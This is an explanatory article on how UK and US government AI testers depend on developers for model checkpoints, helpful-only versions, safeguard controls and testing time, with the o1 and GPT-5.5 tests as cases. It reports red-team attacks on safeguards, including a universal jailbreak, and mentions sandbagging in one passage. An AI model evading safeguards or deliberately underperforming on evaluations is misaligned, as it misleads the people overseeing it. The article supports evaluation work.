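# How government AI testers depend on developers for model versions, time and technical help

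## What is government pre-release testing, and what must the developer supply?

In government pre-release testing, a public body examines an advanced AI model before the company that built it, the developer, releases it to the public. Official documents often call this "pre-deployment testing". The UK and the US each set up a body for this work after concern about AI surged in 2023. Their testers look for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and test the safeguards meant to stop a model from giving that help. They work mostly under voluntary agreements, so the developer has considerable control over which version the testers get, which safeguards are removed, how many days the testing can take and how much its engineers will explain.

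### The two institutes

The British body came first. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" usually means the most capable models of the day), and in November, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, it made the taskforce a permanent AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. In the accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government narrowed the institute's focus to weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and dropped bias and freedom of speech.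 The institute now reports £66 million in funding a year and more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026 the government merged the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's original parent, with the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. It was housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration remade it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigned CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may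 threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses rival countries' systems, serves as the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. The same small office therefore tests companies' models and manages part of the government's relationship with those companies.

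CAISI is small. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. At the exchange rate in that report, UK AISI's annual funding is nearly nine times as large. The extra money pays for staff and computers, but it has not given UK AISI a firmer claim than CAISI to unreleased models.

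### What the companies agreed to

The British claim goes back to May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test new models before release. He described the commitment more loosely in public, saying in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

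That phrase doesn't give a date, define access or mention release. TIME reported that officials had agreed the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the government had obtained. It might have been a copy of each model on secure government machines, or only a link to a model on the company's own computers. The promise also did not automatically extend to the institute. In November 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that it would "seek" the same access for the new body, and acknowledged that the institute's evaluations would depend on it. *Safety first?*, an analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also counts Microsoft among the companies that voluntarily committed to pre-release access before the Bletchley summit.

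The US put its terms in writing a year later, on 29 August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set up a framework for US AISI to receive the company's major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. These terms were clearer about timing than Sunak's phrase, but NIST did not announce which version of a model a company had to hand over, for how long, or with which protections removed. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI later renegotiated its existing agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and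 xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

### No right to a model, and no certificate

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. They wrote shortly after UK AISI had lost access to new models for 17 days at the White House's request. In November 2024 the institute's then director and its chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, described the government's plans to put it on a statutory footing in *Our First Year*. In 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee were still asking for statutory powers for model access. Their report, *Guardrails for growth*, lists the lack of these powers among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework. The MPs also noted that most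 of the firms behind the most advanced models have their headquarters in the US or China, beyond British jurisdiction, so even a statute might be hard to enforce.

CAISI's evaluations also depend on developers' consent. The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to establish "voluntary agreements" with developers, and the department's published list of CAISI's tasks gives it no power to demand a model.

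Neither body certifies models as safe. The AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote in its published approach to evaluations that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe" and was not responsible for release decisions, which stay with the companies. Ilott and Leung write that the tests are not "government safety certificates". CAISI's tasks cover evaluations, guidelines and help with voluntary standards, but not approving models.

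This modesty has a scientific reason as well as a legal one. Testers who see a model do something dangerous know that it can, but they learn much less if nothing dangerous happens. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way, had the wrong version or run out of time. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks. The developer's choices about testing conditions matter because poor conditions are much more likely to make testers miss a real danger than report a false one.

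### One test, from first contact to report

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes both how the institute runs a test and what its staff thought a good test needs.

UK AISI cannot test every model, so it starts by choosing systems according to their likely risk, which it estimates from factors such as training compute and how widely the model will be available. Outsiders can find out some of this about a public model, but little about an unreleased one. The Star reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models. The developer therefore has to tell the institute that a new model is coming.

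The testers do as much as they can before they see the model. They design the experiments, have them reviewed and draft the report, including the kind of headline statements they expect to make. Scientists call this preregistration, and here it mainly saves time later, when a release may be days away. The testers cannot settle the exact wording of their questions or the set-up of their tools in advance, because those depend on how the particular model responds.

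The developer then chooses which checkpoint to give the testers. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, which repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers. Training may continue after the testers receive their copy, and a later checkpoint can behave differently. Only the developer has all the checkpoints, so testers rely on it to tell them how close their copy is to the one customers will use.

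The developer must also give testers access to the model. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, and whoever holds them can run the model on their own machines, study its inner workings and alter it without permission. The UK government asked for weights in 2023 but dropped the request when the companies resisted. Testers usually get API access instead, which lets them send questions to the model on the developer's computers and receive its answers. The developer can cut off this access at any time and could in principle watch what the testers send and receive. Some researchers worried that a company that saw the tests might adjust its model to pass them. Under a compromise described by TIME, the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would type in nothing classified. For instance, they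 ask about a harmless virus that requires the same laboratory skills as a dangerous one. The arrangement protects both sides reasonably well, but because the model runs on the company's computers, the testers have to trust its promise to keep no logs.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train some into the model, so that it refuses certain requests, and add others around it, such as filters that scan questions and answers, or bans on suspicious accounts. Testers need the model as the public will get it, with every safeguard on, to learn whether the safeguards hold. They also need a version without safeguards, ideally a helpful-only model, which lacks the training to refuse, to learn what the model can do if somebody gets past them. The AI Security Institute wrote that evaluators should have both versions, the ability to turn safeguards on and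 off, and a means of giving the model extra training, all of which the developer has to build or enable. In the US, according to NIST, developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

Once testers have a model, they start on elicitation, which means getting it to show its full ability. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed when the tester rewords the request, changes its settings, trains it further or places it in a scaffold. A scaffold is software that lets the model use tools and act over many steps, so that it can run a program, read the error message and try again. UK AISI uses scaffolds for hacking exercises in which the model has to find a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their methods on the tasks they later score, so the institute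 tunes on one set of tasks and scores on another. Its staff wrote that they had a long way to go before they could claim to match the most that a determined attacker might get out of a system.

The developer's engineers have usually spent far longer with the model than outside testers have. UK AISI wants regular technical discussions with them before and during a test, covering what the model can do, which elicitation methods work on it, which safeguards the company plans for the release, and what its internal tests found. Outside testers can check their own results against the internal ones. If the company's engineers got a much higher score on a similar task, the outside testers probably missed something.

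All of this has to fit into the testing window, the time between the testers' first access and the date by which their findings must arrive to affect the release. The developer sets both ends, because it grants the access and picks the launch date. UK AISI's plan was to work in tiers and escalate only when a result gave cause for concern:

| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
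| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some work by outside experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full attempts by experts to draw out harmful help, sometimes trials of how much the model helps human users | Several weeks |

Testers would need more than a month to work through the tiers in order if a model raised concern at each one. The institute described the tiers as an ideal it had not yet reached. To gain time, it was considering doing most of the work on a proxy model, an earlier or similar model that is available sooner. How similar the proxy has to be was an open scientific question.

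Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer, before release if time allows. Someone at the company must read them and decide what to do. Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that attacks safeguards, said in The Star that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back. His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. UK AISI publishes some results and withholds others as sensitive, and it often does not disclose whether a company acted on its findings, according to TIME.

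### Two claims about dependence

Critics who say that testers depend too much on developers may mean that this dependence limits what testers can find. Irving conceded a version of this when he told TIME that, with the access the institute then had, some of the experiments that would give more confidence in a model could only take place inside the companies. The claim is largely technical, and one can check it by comparing what testers found under one set of conditions with what they or others found under better ones.

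The other claim is that dependence limits what testers are willing to say. A tester that needs access to a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whatever it found in the current one. Irving acknowledged this too, saying that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary regime. His remark is good evidence of an incentive, but it does not establish that anyone softened a finding. Many findings stay private, so outsiders can rarely compare what the testers knew with what they published.

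Depending on developers could limit what testers can find without affecting what they are willing to report, or the reverse. Testers who had only a week with an early checkpoint can still say that this was not enough, and testers with every kind of access could find a serious flaw and keep quiet about it. The remedies also differ. A legal right to models would give testers less reason to fear losing access if they criticise a company, but it would do little to help them find flaws unless the law also specified which checkpoint they receive, which safeguards are removed, and how long they have access.

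## Is the version that is tested the version that is released?

The tested version is often not exactly the one released. Developers may keep changing a model after testers receive their copy, so the test results may not hold for the model that customers use.

### What can change after testers get their copy

Developers build a model in two broad stages. They first train a base model on a very large amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Late changes often happen in post-training, and even small ones can change a test score substantially. For example, a model may fail a hacking test because it formats commands incorrectly, even though it has the knowledge needed to break into the server. Extra training on command formats could let it pass without adding to its knowledge of hacking.

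If the developer adds a safeguard such as a filter after the test, ordinary users will get less help with harmful tasks than the testers did. The model's underlying ability doesn't change, though, and anyone who gets around the filter can still use it. The earlier test also gives no evidence of whether the filter works, because the testers never tried to get around it.

A model can become more capable while its weights stay the same. The UK AI Security Institute has listed changes after release that could call for a new test, such as connecting the model to web search, increasing the amount of text it can handle at once, or letting customers train it further. Outsiders can also make a model more capable by publishing a better scaffold. In 2026 the institute found that the ability it measured in AI agents changed with the amount of computing it let them use. If customers can use more computing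 than the testers could, they may get better results from the same weights.

Some of these changes raise a score and others lower it, so testers can't apply a standard correction.

### The "bait-and-switch" worry

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override safety features. It concluded that government testers were vulnerable to a "bait-and-switch", in which tests of the models they receive have little bearing on the models that reach billions of users.

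The Institute was describing a vulnerability, although the phrase suggests deception. It gave no case of a company deliberately giving testers a tamer model than the one it meant to sell. The versions can differ without any deceit, because engineers with a launch date will keep fixing a model after they have sent a copy to the testers, and most people would want them to.

Whether or not the developer is honest, testers with only API access cannot compare the weights of the version they tested with those of the release. An honest developer could solve most of the problem by keeping good records and sharing them, but testers would need a way to check for themselves to guard against a dishonest one.

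### The joint test of o1

OpenAI released o1, an early "reasoning" model trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering, on 5 December 2024. The two government institutes tested it before release, shared their findings with OpenAI, and published them on 18 December. The scores are long out of date, but the test is still useful because the institutes described what was wrong with the copy they tested.

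US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested what they called an "early version" of o1. It lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release and had faults in tool-calling and output formatting. These faults matter because the testers' scaffold has to turn each of the model's replies into a command and run it. The scaffold can't do this if the reply is in the wrong format, even if the idea behind it is good.

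The institutes worked around the problem by rewording prompts and adding simple mechanisms to help the model recover from errors. They tuned these fixes on a separate set of practice tasks and then ran the full tests, but some faults remained. They made more changes using the practice tasks and ran the full tests again. The institutes had described only one full run in their slightly earlier test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Working around the faulty copy of o1 therefore took up part of an already limited period of access.

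The results below come from the technical report and from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the official summary.

| Test | How the institutes scored it | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | At least one success in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| UK: 13 cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | At least one success in ten attempts | 36% | 46% |
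| UK: software engineering tasks | Average success on a single attempt | 50% | 67% |

"Apprentice" level means the skill of someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. The technical report's opening summary gives 46% for both models on these tasks, but the detailed results and the official summary give 36% for o1.

On this evidence, o1 was better than the comparison models at one set of hacking challenges, worse at another, and clearly worse at software work. The institutes concluded that it performed about as well as those models, except in cryptography challenges, where it was more capable.

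### A weak model or a faulty copy?

Either of the two lower scores could come from a weak model or from a faulty copy of a strong one. Suppose a task takes 20 commands, and a faulty copy garbles 3% of its commands with no chance to recover. Even if the original model always solves the task, the copy will solve it only about 54% of the time (0.97^20). A model that never garbles a command but can solve the task only 54% of the time would get the same score. If the copy can recover, a garbled command wastes one step instead of ruining the attempt, which narrows the gap between the copy and the original but doesn't remove it.

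Testers can look for clues in the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. A human reader may spot a sensible command that failed because of a missing bracket, but can't know what the model would have done next if the command had worked. US AISI had experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency review transcripts from its cyber challenges. UK AISI did not check every transcript from its software and reasoning tasks, and acknowledged that its automatic scoring might mark an answer wrong for a minor formatting error.

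Another clue is that o1 did much worse on one UK task than its predecessor, o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September. In the task, "Bugged Tools", a model must answer questions using tools that may be broken, and notice when they are. On a single attempt, o1-preview succeeded 73% of the time and o1 only 24%. The institutes ran the task on 1,000 variants, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It would be odd for a company to launch a successor that had lost two-thirds of its predecessor's score on a basic agent skill, and the institutes had already reported trouble with tool-calling. The faults in the copy seem a plausible cause, but UK AISI did not isolate one. OpenAI was much better placed to find the cause, because it could run a later checkpoint on similar tasks and see whether the problem went away.

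The scaffold may also have affected the UK software result. UK AISI had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's older GPT-4o to find serious errors in its software-task scaffold. It fixed those errors but did not otherwise tune the scaffold for performance. Sonnet was also the model that scored 67%. o1 may have been worse at software, the copy tested may have been faulty, or the scaffold may have suited Sonnet better. The institutes were also comparing an unfinished copy of o1 with finished products, since all the comparison models were public releases.

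The US cyber result is easier to interpret because faults that garble commands can hide ability but are unlikely to create it. o1's lead is therefore probably real, and the safest reading of its score is as a minimum for what it could do. The lead is small, at four challenges out of 40, and each score has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Still, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did.

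The institutes cautioned that a version better optimised for tool use might do better on many of the tests, and wrote that they made no claims about other versions of o1. By the time they published, the public was using one of those other versions.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1's versions

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model. In the card released with o1 on 5 December, OpenAI (2024) wrote only that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model", and that figures for the model in use might vary slightly. Outside readers soon noticed that OpenAI had not run all its own safety tests on the release version. *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, a LessWrong forum post from that month, records the complaint and quotes an OpenAI engineer who blamed the speed of progress, which meant the company had to write system cards more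 often.

On 19 December OpenAI (2024) added a section to the o1 system card that named two checkpoints, a "near-final" one and the one released on 5 December. OpenAI had used the near-final checkpoint for outside testers' attacks on the model and for its own tests of catastrophic risks, and the release version for most of its other safety tests. Both had the same base model, but further post-training had made the release version better at following instructions and output formats. OpenAI judged that its earlier results on the most serious risks still applied. It had also launched another improved o1 on 17 December, which the card did not cover.

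OpenAI did not disclose which checkpoint the institutes had received, but their copy needed the kind of repair that better format-following provides. Such a repair may hardly matter for a multiple-choice biology question but could matter a great deal for a hacking task with dozens of commands, so testers need to judge whether results "still apply" test by test. The institutes could have settled this by running the same tasks on the public o1. The official summary, which NIST last updated in February 2025, contains only the pre-release copy's scores.

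### Which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the institutes test?

The autumn 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes the tested version inconsistently. US AISI and UK AISI wrote in a disclaimer that they had assessed a pre-deployment version and that an updated one might give different findings. Just after that, they identified the tested model as the version available to Anthropic's customers as "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022", which is the public release. They also gave two release dates, 10 October in one place and 22 October in another.

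Both descriptions could be true. Anthropic may have finished the model, given the institutes a copy and then released identical weights, in which case the disclaimer is only standard caution. Or the institutes may have used the public name for a slightly different version. The o1 report is a reason not to rely on the name. There too, the institutes said they had tested a version released on 5 December, although their copy lacked part of the public version's safeguards.

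The developer could easily clear up this kind of doubt by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. This is a short string of characters computed from the weights file, and it changes if any number in the file changes. If the testers' copy and the released copy had the same fingerprint, they would have the same weights. Testers with only API access could not compute the fingerprint, so they would still have to trust the developer, but the developer would have made a specific claim that an auditor could check later. The fingerprint would not cover filters, tools or anything else outside the weights.

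### "Basically identical"

The practice continued after o1. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI was running safety tests on earlier checkpoints, then updating them to improve their performance and abilities before release. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the newspaper that releasing a different model from the one tested was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025) reproduces Criddle's article.

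The article mainly covered how little time OpenAI's staff and outside groups now had for testing, and it did not identify the checkpoints the governments received. OpenAI's reply is plausible if it means the models had the same base and nearly the same knowledge. It is much less reassuring for tests of agents, because OpenAI itself had listed improvements between the two o1 checkpoints. The company could have supported its claim by publishing both checkpoints' scores on the same tests.

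Since then some public accounts have been clearer about versions. In November 2025 UK AISI said its alignment tests, which look for behaviour that goes against what users or developers intend, covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. Readers can therefore tell that the Opus 4.5 results may not describe the final model exactly. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic had said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with configurations that the public never saw. With several checkpoints, testers can measure how much their results change from one to the next, which gives them some basis for estimating how far the final version might differ.

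A case from 2026 shows that testers can be unable to verify the released version even when nobody changes the weights. UK AISI attacked the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works on every kind of request. It got the model to give forbidden hacking advice in response to every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both report that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but that a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying how well the final version worked.

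The test was still useful, because OpenAI learned about a serious weakness and responded. But UK AISI's firm finding concerned safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, and the institute had no result for the final set. This problem arises whenever a developer improves safeguards in response to a test, unless the testers can then test the new version.

### When can a proxy stand in for the final model?

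If testers rarely get the exact release version, they need to know when they can rely on tests of a proxy, such as an earlier model. How safely they can apply the results to the release version depends a good deal on whether the proxy succeeded or failed in those tests.

UK AISI made one such inference in the o1 report. It had found that o1-preview could warn users when a hacking technique might trigger security alerts and advise them on how to avoid this. Because o1 did better on automated tests in the same area, UK AISI judged that o1 would probably have the same ability. This is reasonable, since a newer model that is at least as strong in an area can usually do what its predecessor could do there. It would be far riskier to infer that a new model will fail a dangerous task because an older one did, since developers release new models largely for abilities the old ones lacked.

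For its own safety testing, OpenAI had committed to giving models extra training on specialised material, such as virology, to see how dangerous a determined user could make them. The Financial Times reported that it had done so only in a limited way, on an older and less capable model. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the safety report for o3-mini said that GPT-4o could solve a particular biology task after such training, but gave no equivalent results for newer models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that companies that skip these tests might be underestimating the worst risks of their models.

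Similar average scores are weak evidence that two models are interchangeable. On UK AISI's shorter tasks, which take a human expert less than an hour, o1 averaged 55% on a single attempt and o1-preview 60%. Somebody who looked only at those figures might have accepted o1-preview as a proxy for o1. On individual tasks they were far apart:

| UK task, single attempt | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
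| Average of the shorter tasks | 60% | 55% |
| Bugged Tools | 73% | 24% |
| Local Research (finding facts in stored papers and web pages) | 54% | 73% |

Testers should compare the proxy and the final model on the tasks closest to the danger they care about. If they are worried about automated hacking, finding that the two models answer biology questions similarly doesn't help much.

They also need enough tasks. The institutes calculated their standard errors by dividing the spread of the task scores by the square root of one less than the number of tasks. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about eight percentage points with 40 tasks and about 1.6 with 1,000. A quick check on 40 tasks could therefore show that the final model is much better than the proxy, but it could easily miss an improvement of five or ten points.

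Whether testing a proxy for the final version is good enough depends on the safety margin. Suppose testers would be seriously worried if a model solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks. If the proxy solves 20%, the final version would have to be far better to reach 60%, and a short retest could probably rule that out. If the proxy solves 55%, an ordinary round of post-training might raise the score to 60%, so testers would need to run the full test on the final version.

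Developers already have some of the tools for such comparisons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, the company took anonymised conversations typical of recent use of an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. It then used automatic labelling to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would produce forbidden content. Developers could use the same method to compare a checkpoint that government testers had examined with the version they were about to release. This would detect changes in everyday behaviour fairly well, but it would be much worse at detecting a rare dangerous ability, because few ordinary conversations would require it.

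Test results go out of date even when the tested version exactly matches the one released. In an online discussion of the essay *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, participants agreed that the most capable version of a model usually does not exist yet when the company releases it, because people go on building specialised versions and better scaffolds. OpenAI launched an improved version of o1 12 days after the original release. Testers therefore have to retest models after release to keep their results current. They can then use the public version without the developer's permission, but they have lost the chance to find a problem before the public does.

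## What can testers learn only from a model without safeguards?

Even the exact version that customers will use can't show testers everything a model can do, because it refuses some requests. If it declines to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, testers learn that it refuses that request in that wording, but not whether it could answer correctly. They therefore want a helpful-only model to test what the model can do, as well as the public version to test how well its safeguards hold.

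### What a refusal hides

Suppose testers give a model 100 biology tasks. It refuses 60, solves 32 and fails 8, so its score is 32%. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 32%, if it couldn't have solved any of the tasks it refused, to 92%, if it could have solved all of them. In general, if a model refuses a share r of tasks and solves a share m of all tasks, its true success rate lies between m and m + r.

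Running 10,000 tasks instead of 100 would let testers know the 32% more precisely, but at the same refusal rate the range would still be 60 points wide. A helpful-only model removes that uncertainty because it attempts every task. If it solves 35 of the 100, the model couldn't do most of the tasks it refused. If it solves 85, the model could do most of them, and the developer is relying on safeguards to keep a strong ability from the public.

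Testers who lack a helpful-only model might leave out the refused tasks and report 32 successes in 40 attempts, or 80%. That figure would overstate the model's ability if the refused tasks were harder than the rest. Models tend to refuse the requests that look most dangerous, which may also be the hardest. If the model could have solved only 13 of the 60 tasks it refused, its true success rate across all 100 tasks would be 45%.

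In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, tested a version of GPT-5.5 that still had its trained refusals, although OpenAI had turned off its content filters. A high refusal rate limited SecureBio's analysis of one set of agent tasks. SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" result for those tasks put GPT-5.5 level with models already on the market, but OpenAI's summary of the test doesn't explain how SecureBio made the correction.

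Even the upper limit of m + r can be too low. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 often responded to high-risk questions with brief, general direction and withheld the practical detail. A grader might well count such an answer as a failure, although the model may have known more. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, would mislead testers in the same way. In the invented example, the model might have been able to solve some of the eight tasks it failed.

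The helpful-only version also has to match the safeguarded version in everything except refusals. Testers can check this roughly with the same formula. If the helpful-only version scores well below 32% or well above 92%, either the versions differ in some other way or the testers have miscounted evasive answers as failures. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. In its own biology tests of the model, it used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot for the slowest work, such as trials with human users. It compared the snapshots on automated tests and concluded that their dangerous abilities were similar. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it again means testing a proxy instead of the released model.

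### Why measure an ability that the public can't use?

Results from a helpful-only model matter because somebody may later find a way past the safeguards, and a thief who obtained the weights could train the refusals away. A developer could fairly object that these results exaggerate the danger from ordinary users who ask plainly and give up when refused, since those users only get the guarded version.

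Developers now also give some customers less guarded versions. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks the identity of security professionals and then gives them more help with sensitive hacking work than the public gets. A test of the public version would understate what these customers can do with the product.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups working on chemical or biological weapons. If that is right, releasing such a model safely depends heavily on its safeguards, and testers need to know how much ability those safeguards block.

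As safeguards improve, testers can learn less from the public version of a model about what it could do without them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on the company's flagship model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. This is good for public safety, but outsiders who test only the public version will have more answers blocked.

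### What UK AISI asked for

In October 2024, the AI Security Institute asked for access that included a helpful-only version of the model alongside the release version, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the testers choose. The institute considered it "essential" to bring out a model's full abilities as far as possible, to judge both the risk and whether the developer's protections were sufficient.

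Without a helpful-only version, testers have to get past the safeguards before they can measure the model's ability. The institute listed this among its elicitation methods. It takes skilled people time they could spend on the measurement. The result is also hard to interpret, because a failed attempt leaves the testers with the same wide range as before, and even after a successful one the model may give worse answers than it would without safeguards.

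Testers can use a helpful-only model's score to measure how much of the performance lost to safeguards an attack recovers. Suppose the guarded model scores 32%, an attack on its safeguards raises this to 50%, and the helpful-only version scores 80%. The safeguards lowered the score by 48 points, and the attack recovered 18 of them, or about 38%. Testers who had only the guarded model might mistake 50% for the highest score the model could reach.

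Switches for individual safeguards help testers answer the other question, how well the protection holds. Most models now have several layers of protection. Suppose trained refusals stop 90% of harmful requests and a separate filter also stops 90%. If the two fail independently, 1% of harmful requests will get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If they fail on the same requests, 10% will. A test of the whole system can show how much gets through, but testers have to turn the layers off one at a time to find out how much each contributes. They need to know this because the developer may later change a layer, or an attacker may find a way around it.

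Testers can use a helpful-only model to learn what someone could get from a model that is willing to help. Fine-tuning lets them imitate a more determined attacker, who trains the model for a particular purpose. Testers can do this without holding the weights, by sending training examples to the developer's computers and then questioning the altered copy. The case for giving testers this access is strongest when customers can fine-tune the model themselves, because the developer is then selling the ability that the testers want to examine.

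### What OpenAI and Anthropic supplied in 2025

On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of their work with the government institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes, among other work, UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. These tests began in May and covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both institutes' tests of constitutional classifiers, the filters Anthropic used with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

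| Type of access | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to CAISI and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | "Helpful-only" variants with "certain guardrails removed" | Completely unprotected versions and helpful-only variants |
| Control over safeguards | Some protections and account bans turned off during tests | Several configurations, from unprotected to fully protected |
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Prototypes, including several early versions of its classifiers |
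| Rules behind the safeguards | Internal policy guidance on biological misuse | Detailed content policy, including specific forbidden requests |
| Documents on the safeguards | Details of their design | Design details, known weaknesses and internal reports |
| Signals from inside the safeguards | The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | The scores that the classifiers give |
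| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

According to the two accounts, the companies met the first two of UK AISI's requests and also supplied prototypes and signals from inside the safeguards, which were not on its list. Anthropic wrote that the helpful-only variants let testers score harmful answers precisely and measure ability. Neither account mentions fine-tuning. The companies may have provided it under other arrangements, but the accounts don't show that the institutes got everything they had asked for.

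OpenAI's phrase "certain guardrails removed" also doesn't make clear which guardrails it removed, so the model may still refuse some requests. If it refused 10% of tasks and solved 50%, its true success rate would lie between 50% and 60%. That range is much narrower than 60 points, but if testers would worry at 55%, they still couldn't tell whether the model had reached that level.

This kind of access gives testers advantages that attackers lack. OpenAI acknowledged that UK AISI found some failures that malicious users would have found much harder to reach, because the testers could see how the safeguards worked and could not lose their accounts. OpenAI's engineers also built custom configurations for the tests. A weakness found under these conditions is a real flaw in one part of the system, but outsiders may not be able to exploit it in the finished product.

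According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the company had substantially strengthened the full system by the end of testing. By then, attacks that worked on every kind of request needed sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings. OpenAI inferred that its monitoring would probably catch anyone developing such an attack and eventually lead to a ban. The inference is plausible, but testers can confirm it only by attacking with the bans turned on. They need to test with safeguards off to find weaknesses quickly, and then with everything on to see which of those weaknesses an outsider could use.

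### What the companies disclosed in 2026

In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote that it gave CAISI a checkpoint representative of the launch version and another "with reduced refusals", for biology and hacking tests. UK AISI received the same pair for hacking tests. CAISI's experts used the launch version for their hands-on cyber work and switched to the other when it refused. This let them continue a task after a refusal and still see where the public version would have stopped.

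CAISI's biology tests of GPT-5.5 did not indicate a broad increase in dangerous ability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. This baseline was sensible because stricter refusals could have hidden an improvement if CAISI had compared GPT-5.5 with safeguards to GPT-5 without them. The comparison suggests that CAISI had a helpful-only GPT-5, although OpenAI's 2025 account mentions such versions only in connection with UK AISI.

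OpenAI did not specify which of the two checkpoints produced UK AISI's result, a 66.7% success rate on single attempts at its expert-level hacking tasks, with a margin of about 16 points. If it was the launch version and that version refused any tasks, 66.7% is a minimum for the model's ability, whereas a result from the other checkpoint would be closer to its full ability. OpenAI also didn't report how often either checkpoint refused tasks in the institutes' tests, so readers can't work out how much refusals might have lowered the score.

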